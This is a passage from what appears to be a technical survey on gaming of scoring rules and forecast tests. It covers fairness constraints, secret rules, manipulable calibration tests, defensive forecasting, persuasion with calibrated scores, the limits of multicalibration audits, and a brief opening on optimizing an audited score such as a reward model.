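Fairness constraints can backfire in a similar way. In *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) compare an ordinary classifier with one trained to reduce the gap between two groups' acceptance or error rates. They prove that when both classifiers apply a cut-off to a single score, gaming can make the fair classifier less fair than the ordinary one if and only if the fair one has the higher cut-off.

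Suppose the gap between the groups is widest at a cut-off of 50, the ordinary classifier uses 60, and the fair one uses 70 to narrow the gap. If everyone can add 20 points, these cut-offs act like 40 and 50 on unaided scores, so the fair classifier now has the widest gap. Estornell and colleagues found that such reversals were common in experiments on several datasets. Their theorem doesn't apply directly to multicalibration, which does not equalize acceptance rates.

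Diana and colleagues train a classifier to minimize the error rate of the worst-off group after everyone has responded to it, given each group's costs of changing features. This is probably the closest existing work to a group guarantee that still holds after gaming. However, it concerns classification errors, not probabilities, and assumes that each person belongs to only one group, whereas multicalibration's groups overlap. One could split the overlapping groups into every combination of memberships, but the method would then need the costs for each combination.

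Alhanouti and Naghizadeh ask when rules encourage improvement. They assume that improvement costs more than manipulation but raises scores further. Suppose coaching adds 10 points and studying adds 25, and both are worth their cost if they secure a college place. With a cut-off of 60, people at 50–59 buy coaching and people at 35–49 study. If the college raises the cut-off to 70, people at 45–59 study, and only those at 60–69, who are already qualified, buy coaching. But people at 35–44 no longer study.

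If an institution lowers the cut-off to 50 for a disadvantaged group to equalize acceptance rates, people at 40–49 can now get in by coaching instead of studying. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that fairness constraints can weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve in this way. In their simulations, which used credit score statistics, an institution that anticipated gaming could meet the same constraint and keep the incentive.

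### Keeping the rule secret

Gaming can continue even if an institution hides its rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) notes that people who don't know the rule will still try to improve their chances. They can guess it from other people's results, and *How Strategic Agents Respond* considers applicants who ask a language model where to put their effort. Secrecy also conflicts with giving outsiders query access, because anyone who can query a predictor can look for files that score highly.

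Partial secrecy sometimes gives higher accuracy than full disclosure. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), the institution announces several possible rules and uses only one. On data that a rule could classify perfectly, a classifier that ignored gaming was 62.9 percent accurate, and one that anticipated it under full disclosure was 88.4 percent accurate. Accuracy rose to 94.5 percent with two announced rules and 99.2 percent with three. With three, the institution used the rule that ignored gaming.

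*Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to fairness constraints. Publishing the constraint can lead to the reversals that Estornell and colleagues described, while hiding it lowers the number of qualified people accepted. The paper proposes publishing a list of possible constraints without saying which is in force. In its experiments, this led to smaller gaps between groups and more qualified people being accepted than either publishing or hiding the constraint. But the paper also proves that people who keep applying eventually work out the true constraint, so it isn't clear why the advantage over full disclosure should last.

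People also respond differently to a partly disclosed rule when some can change their features more easily than others. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) models applicants who see a noisy version of a scoring rule. If applicants take it at face value, the group that can change more easily puts more effort into changes that don't help, and with enough noise it ends up worse off than the other group. Both groups do best in this case if the institution reveals everything, so closing the gap by withholding information makes everyone worse off. If applicants instead weigh the noisy version against what they already believed, the gap is often smallest at an intermediate level of disclosure.

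## Passing forecast tests without knowledge

Forecasters can adapt to the test used to judge them, just as applicants adapt to a scoring rule. A *forecast test* takes a sequence of forecasts and outcomes and returns pass or fail. It is *manipulable* if a forecaster who knows nothing about the outcomes can pass it with high probability, whatever the outcomes are. Economists and statisticians showed that calibration is manipulable, and then that nearly every practical test is. Researchers later studied whether limits on computing power change this.

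### Calibration in any weather

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration without knowing anything about the weather. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected their paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". Hart's own short proof, found in 1995, treats forecasting as a game against a rainmaker who chooses the weather.

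If the rainmaker can predict the forecasts, the forecaster will fail the test. The rainmaker makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. The forecaster therefore has to choose forecasts at random. The rainmaker may know all past forecasts, but not today's random draw.

1. Allow only ten forecasts (5, 15, 25 percent and so on up to 95) and fix the number of days, so that both players have finitely many strategies.
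2. Suppose the rainmaker announces a strategy in advance, which may itself involve random choices. Each day the forecaster works out the probability of rain under that strategy and rounds it to the nearest allowed forecast, which adds an error of at most 5 points.
3. Over 1,000 days, chance variation in the weather adds an average error of at most another 5 points, so the expected calibration error is at most 10 points.
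4. Apply John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928. In a finite game with random strategies, a player who can secure a result against each opposing strategy known in advance also has a single strategy that secures it against all of them.

The forecaster can therefore keep the expected error within 10 points without knowing what the rainmaker will do. In general, N³ days are enough for an error of 1/N.

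Checking more subsets of days does not expose the ignorant forecaster either. In an example from Foster and Vohra's *Calibration* (2011), two dry days and two rainy days alternate forever. A constant forecast of 50 percent is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days, but it is off by 50 points on days that follow two dry days, when it always rains. However, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can, in the long run, pass every check that a computer program could carry out. Dwork and colleagues call such a collection of checks the "moral equivalent" of multicalibration for sequences of forecasts. Passing them guarantees that the forecasts will eventually agree with the past record, but not that they will predict the next day well.

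### Any test that accepts the truth

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that ignorant forecasters can pass many tests besides calibration. Suppose a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days, and anyone who announces the true probabilities has at least a 95 percent chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Then an ignorant forecaster can also have at least a 95 percent chance of passing, whatever sequence of outcomes occurs.

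A one-day test is the simplest example of how a forecaster can pass without knowledge. The test can fail a forecaster only when something happens that the forecast gave a probability of 5 percent or less, since otherwise it would fail true forecasts too often. A forecaster who says 50 percent will therefore always pass.

Ten days of yes-or-no outcomes can form 1,024 sequences. If a forecaster says 50 percent every day, the test may fail them on up to 51 of those sequences, and the actual outcomes could follow one of those 51. The forecaster therefore has to vary the forecasts at random, so that no sequence leads to failure more than 5 percent of the time.

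The minimax argument shows that a forecaster can pass a test without knowledge. Suppose Nature announces how it will produce the outcomes, for example by tossing a coin to choose between a wet climate and a dry one. That strategy and the weather so far determine the probability of rain each day. If the forecaster announces those probabilities, the forecasts are correct and must pass the test. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy Nature could announce, and by the minimax theorem, one random strategy works against all of them.

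Keeping the test secret does not help much. Foster and Vohra note that the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random draw from known tests, and if the true probabilities pass each of those tests, they also pass the mixture.

Penalties don't help either. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, consider a tester who pays for forecasts and fines anyone who fails. Suppose the payment is 1 and the fine is 10. An informed forecaster fails at most 5 percent of the time, and so expects to gain at least 0.5. An ignorant forecaster who uses Sandroni's strategy can also expect to gain at least 0.5.

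### Ways to expose an ignorant forecaster

Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a non-manipulable test by requiring the forecaster to submit a complete theory in advance, not just daily forecasts. The theory must give the probability of rain after every possible history, including histories that never occur. The true theory passes with probability one. For any random way of choosing theories, there are infinite sequences of weather on which the chosen theory is certain to fail. These sequences are "most" sequences in a topological sense, but they may be very improbable. An ignorant forecaster who can list finitely many plausible climates can still pass with probability close to one if the weather follows any climate on the list.

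This test needs hypothetical forecasts. Eran Shmaya proved in 2008 that any test using only the forecasts made along the way is manipulable, apart from tests too irregular for standard probability theory. In outcome indistinguishability, query access similarly lets the auditor ask for predictions about cases that aren't in the records.

A test can also screen out ignorant forecasters if we limit the climates it has to accept. Suppose everyone agrees that it rains either with probability 0.9 every day or with probability 0.1 every day, and the forecaster must say which before the first day. An ignorant forecaster has to guess. The mixture of the two climates is no longer an acceptable answer, so the minimax argument fails. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such restrictions to separate informed forecasters from ignorant ones. The best tests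 compare the probability the forecaster gave to the observed outcomes with the probability a hypothetical outside observer would have given them.

Expertise can also mean knowing how to find things out. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) studies a contract that pays a fixed sum, asks the forecaster which outcome is least likely, and imposes a penalty if that outcome occurs. In the paper's example, one of two models is true, and each assigns a probability of 3/4 to a different outcome. A real expert can run a pilot study that points to the right model three times out of four.

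Suppose the payment is 4.5, the penalty is 10 and the study costs 0.5. A charlatan who finds both models equally likely expects to face the penalty half the time and lose 0.5, and so refuses the contract. By running the study, the expert cuts the risk of the penalty to 3/8 and expects to gain 0.25. But a charlatan who firmly believes in one model expects to face the penalty only a quarter of the time, and accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan. If experts can't learn anything new, such a contract can't deter any charlatan.

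### Limits on computing power

Sandroni's theorem allows the ignorant forecaster unlimited computing power. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) shows that this assumption matters. It gives a test that runs in time proportional to the length of the record, but any ignorant forecaster that can always pass the test must be able to factor large numbers.

The test treats the sequence of zeros and ones as a number followed by a proposed list of its prime factors. A forecaster fails only if the list is correct and the forecasts made after the number appeared gave that list a probability below, say, 5 percent.

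Informed forecasters rarely fail, because each number has only one correct list of factors, and if that list's true probability is below 5 percent, it appears less than 5 percent of the time. But an ignorant forecaster has to pass on every sequence, including one that gives the correct factors of a number hundreds of digits long, so the forecasts must give the correct list a probability of at least 5 percent. Anyone could then draw lists at random from the forecasts, check each one by multiplication, and find the factors in 20 attempts or fewer on average. Much commercial encryption relies on nobody being able to factor such numbers efficiently.

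In a second test, the outcomes encode a dialogue in which a powerful prover convinces a weak verifier that a statement is true. An ignorant forecaster must be able to solve every problem in PSPACE to pass this test. The same class appears in the results on query access.

In *Can theories be tested?*, Chung, Lui and Pass (2013) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. If Nature runs in polynomial time, then for every polynomial-time test that informed forecasters pass, some ignorant polynomial-time forecaster also passes with high probability.

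The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about Nature. Fortnow and Vohra require the forecaster to pass on every sequence, so Nature may write down factors that no efficient procedure could find. An efficient Nature could defeat the forecaster on the factoring test only by writing the correct factors. If Nature can work them out from the earlier outcomes, an efficient forecaster can too.

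This explanation assumes that Nature has no private memory. With private memory, Nature could secretly choose two large primes, publish their product and reveal the primes afterwards. Nature can do all of this quickly, but the forecaster would have to factor the product. The theorem therefore can't cover such a Nature unless factoring is easy. Real processes often depend on things that nobody has recorded, so the theorem is probably less relevant to practical forecasting than it first seems.

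To be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster also needs more computing time than the test. Fortnow and Vohra prove that, for any time limit on forecasters, a test with somewhat more time can catch every ignorant forecaster within that limit. To catch one, the test simulates the forecaster and builds a sequence of outcomes, each of which the forecaster gave a probability of at most one half. After five days, the forecaster has given the sequence a probability of at most 1/32, or about 3 percent. If the sequence then occurs, the test fails anyone who gave it less than 5 percent. True forecasts still pass at least 95 percent of the time.

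### Defensive forecasting

Hart's proof shows that a good strategy exists, but not what to forecast each day. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced a practical method, *defensive forecasting*, in 2005. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes it as bookkeeping that corrects past mistakes without trying to foresee anything.

In the simplest case, the average forecast has to match the frequency of rain. The forecaster keeps a running total of the outcomes (1 for rain, 0 for dry) minus the forecasts, forecasts 1 if the total is positive, and forecasts 0 otherwise. This amounts to repeating yesterday's weather. After T days, the sum of the forecasts is either the number of rainy days or one less, so the average forecast differs from the frequency of rain by at most 1/T.

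Most tests weight each day's error by some function of the circumstances and the forecast, such as one that equals 1 on Mondays and 0 on other days. To pass many such tests at once, the forecaster computes a score S(p) for each possible forecast p. The score adds up past errors, giving the most weight to days that the tests would treat like today if the forecast were p.

1. If S(1) is at least 0, forecast 1.
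2. If not, and S(0) is at most 0, forecast 0.
3. Otherwise, S changes sign between 0 and 1, so search for a p where S(p) = 0 and forecast that.

Whatever the weather does, today's error never reinforces the accumulated errors. The average weighted error therefore shrinks as 1/√T. If each day's vector of weights has length at most 1, the average is at most 0.01 after 10,000 days. The third step requires weights that vary continuously with the forecast. To get ordinary calibration, the forecaster can round at random to a grid, for instance reporting 0.89 as 0.90 four times out of five and as 0.85 otherwise.

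Perdomo and Recht point out that these forecasts satisfy an online form of outcome indistinguishability. On every test in the class, the outcomes look like random draws from the forecasts, even if an adversary chose the outcomes.

A forecaster can pass some weak tests while ignoring the outcomes. Suppose the forecaster must announce a rainfall amount each day so that actual rainfall stays below it on 90 percent of days. Announcing an impossibly high amount on nine days out of ten and a negative amount on the tenth meets this requirement exactly. Requiring the right frequency within groups of similar days and forecasts rules out this trick. Perdomo and Recht stress that, even then, forecasts are only as good as the baseline they are compared against.

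*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the method from yes-or-no outcomes to generating data. For example, the method can predict text by giving, after each *token* (a word or part of a word), a probability for every possible next token. It can pass infinitely many tests at once, such as all those that apply a linear function to a numerical summary of the text so far. If the summaries and the linear functions both have length at most 1, the average error is at most 0.04 after 10,000 tokens. However, the method is given the real text so far before each prediction, so the guarantee doesn't show that it could write a convincing page of its own.

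Another example is daily rainfall in all 50 American states. The tests check the average rainfall in each state and how rainfall in each pair of states varies together. The method passes these tests with a distribution over only 51 possible rainfall maps each day. A test of other features of the maps might easily distinguish them from real weather.

### Comparison with the actual Nature

A forecast test must pass anyone who forecasts the true probabilities, whatever those are. An ignorant forecaster therefore needs to do only as well as the true probabilities would in the world where they do worst on the test. Outcome indistinguishability instead compares the predictor with Nature, the process that produced the records.

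Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a procedure that measures the gap between two groups' outcome rates and answers 0 with probability equal to the gap. If 80 percent of one group repays and 20 percent of the other, the procedure answers 0 on real outcomes with probability 0.6. If an answer of 1 counted as a pass, the true probabilities would fail 60 percent of the time, so this is not an acceptable forecast test. It still works as a distinguisher. A predictor that gives everyone 0.5 produces simulated outcomes with almost no gap, so the procedure rarely answers 0 on them, and this difference from its answers on real outcomes exposes the predictor.

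An ignorant forecaster can pass even a comparison with Nature by using defensive forecasting, if cases arrive one at a time. Having to commit to a predictor in advance matters more. Suppose all borrowers repay with probability 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in another. A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can soon tell which world it is. A bank that must score everyone beforehand, with no past data, can't tell, and a compromise score of 0.5 is wrong by 0.4 in both worlds.

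An audit of a fixed predictor on new cases can therefore show that its maker learned something. An audit of scores that the bank updates after every repayment is weaker evidence, because the bank may be able to pass it by bookkeeping alone.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Calibration doesn't show whether a forecaster has used the available information. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates this with weather that alternates between rain and sun. One forecaster gives a 100 percent chance of rain on rainy days and 0 percent on sunny days, and another says 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

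The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters. It is the sum of two parts, a *calibration score* and a *refinement score*. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days that received it. The refinement score measures how much the weather varies among days with the same forecast. The table adds a third forecaster, who separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly but assigns them the wrong probabilities.

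| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The third forecaster's mistake is easy to repair. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast lowers the Brier score in the long run by at least the calibration score, whatever the weather does. This requires no knowledge of the weather. But no such relabeling can separate rainy days from dry ones for the forecaster who always says 50 percent.

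Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of experts than calibration alone. But it has no natural pass mark. If rain were a daily coin toss, nobody could do better than 0.25 in the long run, so a score of 0.25 could reflect either ignorance or unpredictable weather. A tester can distinguish the two only by comparing forecasters on the same days.

### Steering a decision maker with calibrated forecasts

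An informed forecaster may prefer to withhold information. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert who knows how the outcomes arise and has a stake in what the decision maker does. The decision maker checks the expert's past forecasts for calibration and, if they pass, trusts new ones.

Suppose a broker knows that 30 of 100 loan applicants will repay and 70 will default, and earns a fee for each loan. The bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 0.6. Honest scores of 1 and 0 lead to 30 loans. But the broker can mix 20 of the defaulters with the 30 borrowers who will repay, score all 50 at 0.6, and score the remaining 50 at 0. Exactly 60 percent of the first group repay and none of the second, so the scores are perfectly calibrated and the bank makes 50 loans.

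At the earlier costs of 3 for each default and 2 for each refused repayer, the 20 defaults cost the bank 60. Refusing everyone would also have cost 60, so the bank gains nothing from the broker's knowledge, though honest scores would have let it avoid any loss.

Jain and Perchet show that when the process producing the outcomes is statistically stable over time, the expert can find the best long-run strategy by solving a one-time problem of this kind, in which the expert decides which cases to pool. The decision maker does not gain by dropping the calibration test and favoring whichever action has done best on average so far, and the expert can then do at least as well, and sometimes better.

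The sender doesn't need to know the true probabilities. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) considers a sender who has only a finite dataset and wants to influence several decision makers. The predictions must be *decision-calibrated*, meaning that they are right on average over the cases in which they lead a given decision maker to a given action. The paper's algorithm finds a decision-calibrated predictor that is nearly the best for the sender. With a single decision maker, the sender does as well as a fully informed sender limited to the same class of predictors, even though the dataset is far too small to learn the full distribution.

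Under decision calibration, the bank can't do noticeably better by systematically replacing one action with another, such as refusing everyone the broker scored at 0.6. The pooled score would fail multicalibration only if some group in the class, such as people with missed payments, helped separate the 20 defaulters from the 30 good borrowers.

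## Errors outside the auditor's reach

The broker's pooled score can pass a multicalibration audit if the group class is too limited, and so can an inaccurate score that nobody designed to mislead. Even if the population never changes, a predictor that passes every test in the class can give probabilities far from the true ones. Someone who can run a test outside the class may profit from the difference.

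### A wrong model that passes every efficient test

In the earlier example, half the patients are certain to survive, half are certain to die, and no efficient algorithm can tell which are which. Predicting 0.5 for everyone passes every efficient test but is off by 0.5 for each person, the largest average error a perfectly calibrated predictor can have. People who share a score of v have true probabilities that average v, so their average distance from v is at most 2v(1 − v), which is never more than 0.5.

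Dwork and colleagues regard a prediction of 0.5 as the best computationally feasible understanding of such a population. But they acknowledge that their method can learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect. They conclude that trying to recover Nature's true laws from observations alone is futile, since no efficient analyst could refute the random model.

This example assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two halves. Real auditors check much smaller classes, and the errors they miss may be easy for someone else to find.

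### Three attributes

Suppose each borrower has three yes-or-no attributes, such as owning a car, renting a home and having a savings account, each determined at random and independently of the others. A borrower repays with probability 0.9 if an odd number of the attributes are yes, and with probability 0.1 otherwise.

| Number of yes attributes | Share of borrowers | True probability | Flat score |
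|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The auditor checks every group defined by at most two attributes, such as car owners who rent. At least one attribute still varies within each of these groups, so half of the members have an odd number of attributes and half have an even number. One half has a true probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the average in every group is exactly 0.5. A flat score of 0.5 is therefore perfectly multicalibrated on this class, but it is wrong by 0.4 for every borrower, and the auditor could not detect this with any amount of data.

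Multicalibration still rules out some errors. A score of 0.1 for the odd borrowers and 0.9 for the even ones also averages 0.5 in every group, so it is multiaccurate even though it is wrong by 0.8 for everyone. It isn't multicalibrated, because 90 percent of the people who score 0.1 repay. A multicalibrated score can average away differences between people, but it can't reverse them across the whole population.

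A bank that can count each applicant's yes attributes can use the count to decide whom to accept. At the earlier costs of 3 for a default and 2 for refusing someone who would have repaid, a bank that follows the flat score refuses everyone and loses an average of 1 per applicant. Lending only to applicants with an odd number of yes attributes reduces that loss to 0.25.

The gain can also come at someone else's expense. Suppose a lender has made 1,000 of these loans, each worth 1 if repaid and nothing otherwise. An investor offers to buy any of them at a price equal to the audited score, 0.50. The lender keeps the 500 odd loans and sells the 500 even ones. The investor pays 250 for loans that return about 50.

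The lender's expected gain per loan in the portfolio is E[c(x)(p(x) − y)], where c(x) is 1 for the loans the lender sells and 0 for the rest. Multiaccuracy limits this quantity for groups in the class. A lender who chose loans using only two of the three attributes would gain nothing, while the lender who uses all three gains 0.2 per loan.

### Which classes leave no gap

*Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact condition for multicalibration to force a predictor to equal the true probabilities. On every part of the population where the true probabilities vary, at least one function in the class must have a lower squared error than the best constant prediction. The result applies to classes in which rescaling or shifting a function gives another function in the class, as with linear functions and regression trees.

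The two-attribute class fails this condition. The best constant prediction is 0.5, which has an average squared error of 0.25, and no function of two attributes has a lower error. A function of all three attributes can reach 0.09.

The number of groups in a class is a poor guide to whether it meets the condition. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that a constant prediction remains approximately multicalibrated on even a very large number of randomly chosen groups. If we choose 5,000 people at random from a population of 10,000 of these borrowers, half odd and half even, their average true probability typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.004. Even among a million such groups, the largest difference would probably be only about 0.02.

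Multicalibration on a small class can be a much stronger requirement if the groups suit the population. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* uses a population with m rising steps in its lower bound. For that population, a number of groups that grows only as a power of log m is enough to keep the average prediction error at or below the multicalibration error times a factor proportional to log m. But the designers of that class knew the probabilities would rise in steps, and auditors seldom know the pattern of the probabilities in advance.

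### Where the gap comes from

An auditor may have too little computing power to check the right groups. In the example, checking groups of three attributes would be enough. With 100 attributes, pairs define 19,800 groups and triples about 1.3 million. Moving from pairs to triples increases the data needed by less than half, but a search that checks the groups one by one takes 65 times as long.

A pattern that depends on whether an odd number of four attributes are present would still escape detection, and checking groups of four would multiply the running time by about 48 again. Shortcuts are unreliable because searching a rich class is hard in general. For example, a common method for fitting decision trees adds one split at a time and keeps only the splits that reduce the error. It would stop immediately here because no single attribute reduces the error.

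The auditor may also lack information. If the files don't record savings accounts, more computing power can't improve on the flat score, but a lender who knows about the accounts from another source can still sell the bad loans. The remedy is to add the missing information to the files and resume the audit. Dwork and colleagues note that a person may be able to do this easily even when no algorithm could infer the information from the existing file. But the information may be expensive to collect, and borrowers may have good reasons to keep it private.

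With too few cases, a real error can look like chance. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 borrowers and checks all 1.3 million triples. A group with 125 members has a standard error of about 0.045, and with so many groups, some could show gaps of nearly five standard errors by luck, so the auditor can trust only gaps wider than about 0.22. The pattern in the example would stand out, but a weaker one, with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, would not. Detecting the weaker pattern would take about 5,000 borrowers. Full multicalibration is more demanding, since halving the tolerance takes about eight times as much data.

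Researchers who work with medical data are often pessimistic about calibrating predictions for every combination of patient characteristics. Jessica, a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes papers on medical risk prediction that dismiss this goal as "utopic". Another paper she discusses describes the data requirements as too extreme but still recommends testing for groups with poor calibration.

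Groups below the minimum size receive no protection. Lowering the minimum from 5 percent of the population to 0.5 percent takes ten times as much data for the same reliability. If α and λ are both 0.1, the smallest cell the auditor must check at the 5 percent minimum contains one person in 2,000, so finding 100 people in that cell requires 200,000 cases. At the 0.5 percent minimum, it requires two million. Someone can exploit these errors by combining many small groups, and the combination may not belong to the class even if it is large.

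Finally, somebody has to choose the class. Hansen and colleagues observe that theorists often work with potentially infinite classes, while practitioners prefer a short list of groups they consider morally important, defined by attributes such as race, sex and ethnicity. If the bank chooses the groups, it can leave out the revealing ones. If a regulator publishes the list in advance, the bank can correct its errors on those groups and ignore the others. In the experiments with MCGrad, methods that corrected only listed groups did much less to reduce errors on unlisted groups.

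A regulator could keep the class of groups it will check secret until the bank has committed to a predictor, but an honest bank would then have no guarantee of passing. The regulator could also let outsiders propose groups. Checking a proposed group takes less computation than searching for one, because it only requires estimating the group's average outcome at each score. However, the people who know about the most profitable errors have little reason to report them.

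### What experts add

Human experts can help measure the gap, because they may know more than the files contain or interpret the same data better. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses multicalibration to group cases that look alike to a class of predictive models. Within each group, the predictions of every model in the class have a covariance of at most α with the outcome. The paper then checks whether an expert's judgment still helps predict outcomes within a group.

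A straight line fitted to the expert's judgments within the subset has a lower squared error than any model in the class, by at least four times the squared covariance between judgment and outcome, minus 2α. For the two-attribute class, all the borrowers in the earlier example form a single subset with α = 0. A loan officer who approves exactly the odd borrowers has a covariance of 0.2 with repayment, so the officer's judgments reduce the squared error by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09.

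They also prove that if some yes-or-no rule in the class could account for everything the expert contributes within a subset, the covariance there could not exceed √(α/2), which is 0.1 when α is 0.02. The loan officer's covariance is 0.2, so no rule in the class could account for everything the officer contributes.

One study applied the method to eight leading models from a public competition in reading chest X-rays. The models were trained on 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. Eight radiologists examined 500 new X-rays. The majority vote of five of them served as the true diagnosis, and the other three were compared with the models.

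For *atelectasis*, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well overall. But in a subset of 148 patients, 29.6 percent of the total, all eight models diagnosed atelectasis in every patient, so their diagnoses could not distinguish patients who had it from those who didn't.

| | Share of sick patients identified | Share of healthy patients cleared |
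|---|---|---|
| Every model | 100% | 0% |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% |

By these percentages, 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. Radiologist 1 correctly cleared 18 healthy patients but missed 17 sick ones, so replacing the models with this radiologist would hardly change the number of correct diagnoses. The radiologist's opinion is more useful as additional information. About 79 percent of the patients whom radiologist 1 considered sick had the condition, compared with 49 percent of the others. Adjusting the probabilities to reflect this difference would modestly lower the average squared error in the subset, from 0.203 to 0.187.

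The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they must have read the images differently from the eight models. Eight models is a very small class, and a ninth might capture what the radiologists saw. Using other radiologists' votes as the truth may also overstate the radiologists' accuracy, since people with the same training may make the same mistakes. The results were similar for two other conditions, but there was too little data to tell for the remaining two.

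A second experiment used a richer class. Participants looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A model built from small regression trees was given only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for the best set of participants. But among photographs that the model scored alike, the participants' guesses helped predict the outcome. This may simply be because the participants could see the whole photograph.

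Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, repeated the exercise with real decisions about 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score uses nine recorded characteristics to estimate whether a patient needs hospital treatment. The physicians admitted 86 percent of the patients, although only about 42 percent needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days or returned after being sent home.

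The most direct test would compare patients with identical records, but the 2,893 patients in the training data formed 669 such groups, most with only a few members. The researchers instead built a predictor that small trees could not noticeably improve, which left seven subsets to check. Among 724 other patients, the physicians' decisions still correlated with the outcomes within these subsets. The researchers take this as evidence that the physicians used something that small trees could not extract from the records. The correlation may be slightly too high, because a discharged patient who needed treatment but neither returned nor died counts as healthy.

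Adding the physicians' decisions reduced the average squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not a significant improvement. Their judgment helped more where the algorithm was least useful. One policy asked the physician only about patients in a single subset and automated 86 percent of decisions. Among patients who didn't need the hospital, it reduced the share admitted from 77.0 to 53.6 percent, but it caught only 97.4 percent of those who did need it, below the 99 percent minimum in clinical guidelines.

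If an expert outperforms a class of a few available models, that may only show that a better model is possible. If the class contained every rule that an efficient algorithm can compute, an expert with no more computing power than such an algorithm could add something only by knowing things that aren't in the files. No existing method can search such a class, so experiments comparing experts with models can't establish that the experts have information missing from the files.

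### Whether limited protection is enough

There is a good argument that errors nobody can find do no harm. To profit from a wrong score, someone has to pick out the cases where it is wrong. If the class contains every selection rule that people can compute, nobody can gain more than the tolerance by betting at prices set by the score, and users can do no better with any other rule available to them. Similarly, most ciphers are useful even though unlimited computing power would break them, because nobody has unlimited computing power.

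Cryptographers choose problems they believe are far too hard for anyone to solve, which leaves a wide margin of safety. But an auditor's class usually reflects the auditor's own resources, so a bank with slightly more resources may be able to search beyond it. In the three-attribute example, one more attribute is enough.

Private information matters as well as computing power. If a secret key determines who has a true probability of 1, the population can look random to every efficient observer without the key, while anyone who has it can identify those people almost instantly. The claim that no efficient party can exploit the error therefore needs an assumption about what insiders know.

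Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove a related result about users who can choose when to follow a score. If a predictor differs from the true probabilities, there is some set of cases on which it is less accurate than a constant prediction. For example, a user could rely on the flat score only for odd borrowers, where its squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a constant prediction of 0.9. No predictor learned from limited data can be safe against every such choice.

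Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability can protect users whose choices follow simple rules, such as a physician who ignores the score for patients with high blood pressure or one who ignores it for patients over 65. If the class includes these rules and the product of each rule and each rival model, the excess error is at most 6α divided by the share of cases for which the user relies on the score. With α at 0.001, the bound is 0.03 for a user who relies on the score for a fifth of patients. For a user who relies on it for one patient in a hundred, the bound is 0.6, which is too large to offer any protection.

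The case for limited protection is strongest when the threat comes from neglect or from ordinary users with simple habits. It is weaker when the bank or vendor under audit has more computing power or better information than its auditor, though the auditor's right to query the predictor may narrow this advantage.

Repayment outcomes can also reveal exploitation. After buying 20 of the lender's loans, the investor expects about 10 repayments and sees about 2. The investor can then record in the files that the lender chose to sell, and lower the price accordingly. No such evidence appears when the people harmed are borrowers whom the bank refuses.

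## Using an audited score as an objective

The lender who sold loans to the investor exploited errors in the score without trying to raise it, but other people try to make the score as high as possible. A loan officer may earn a bonus for a high average score, and AI developers train language models to write text that scores highly on a *reward model*, a learned predictor of human judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of such training, asks what a good fit to human preferences still guarantees once a developer optimizes the fitted reward. For an audited score, part of the answer follows from the definitions.

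### How selection magnifies a small error

Suppose an optimizer picks a set S of cases that belongs to the group class. On the population-wide scale, the audit guarantees that |E[c(x)(p(x) − y)]| ≤ α, where c(x) is 1 for cases in S and 0 for all others. The left-hand side is the probability of S multiplied by the gap between the average prediction and the average outcome in S. Dividing both sides by that probability gives

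average overestimate within S ≤ α / Pr(S).

With α = 0.01, the average overestimate can be as high as 0.1 when an optimizer selects the top 10 percent. When it selects the top 1 percent, the limit rises to 1, the largest possible error, so there is no useful guarantee.

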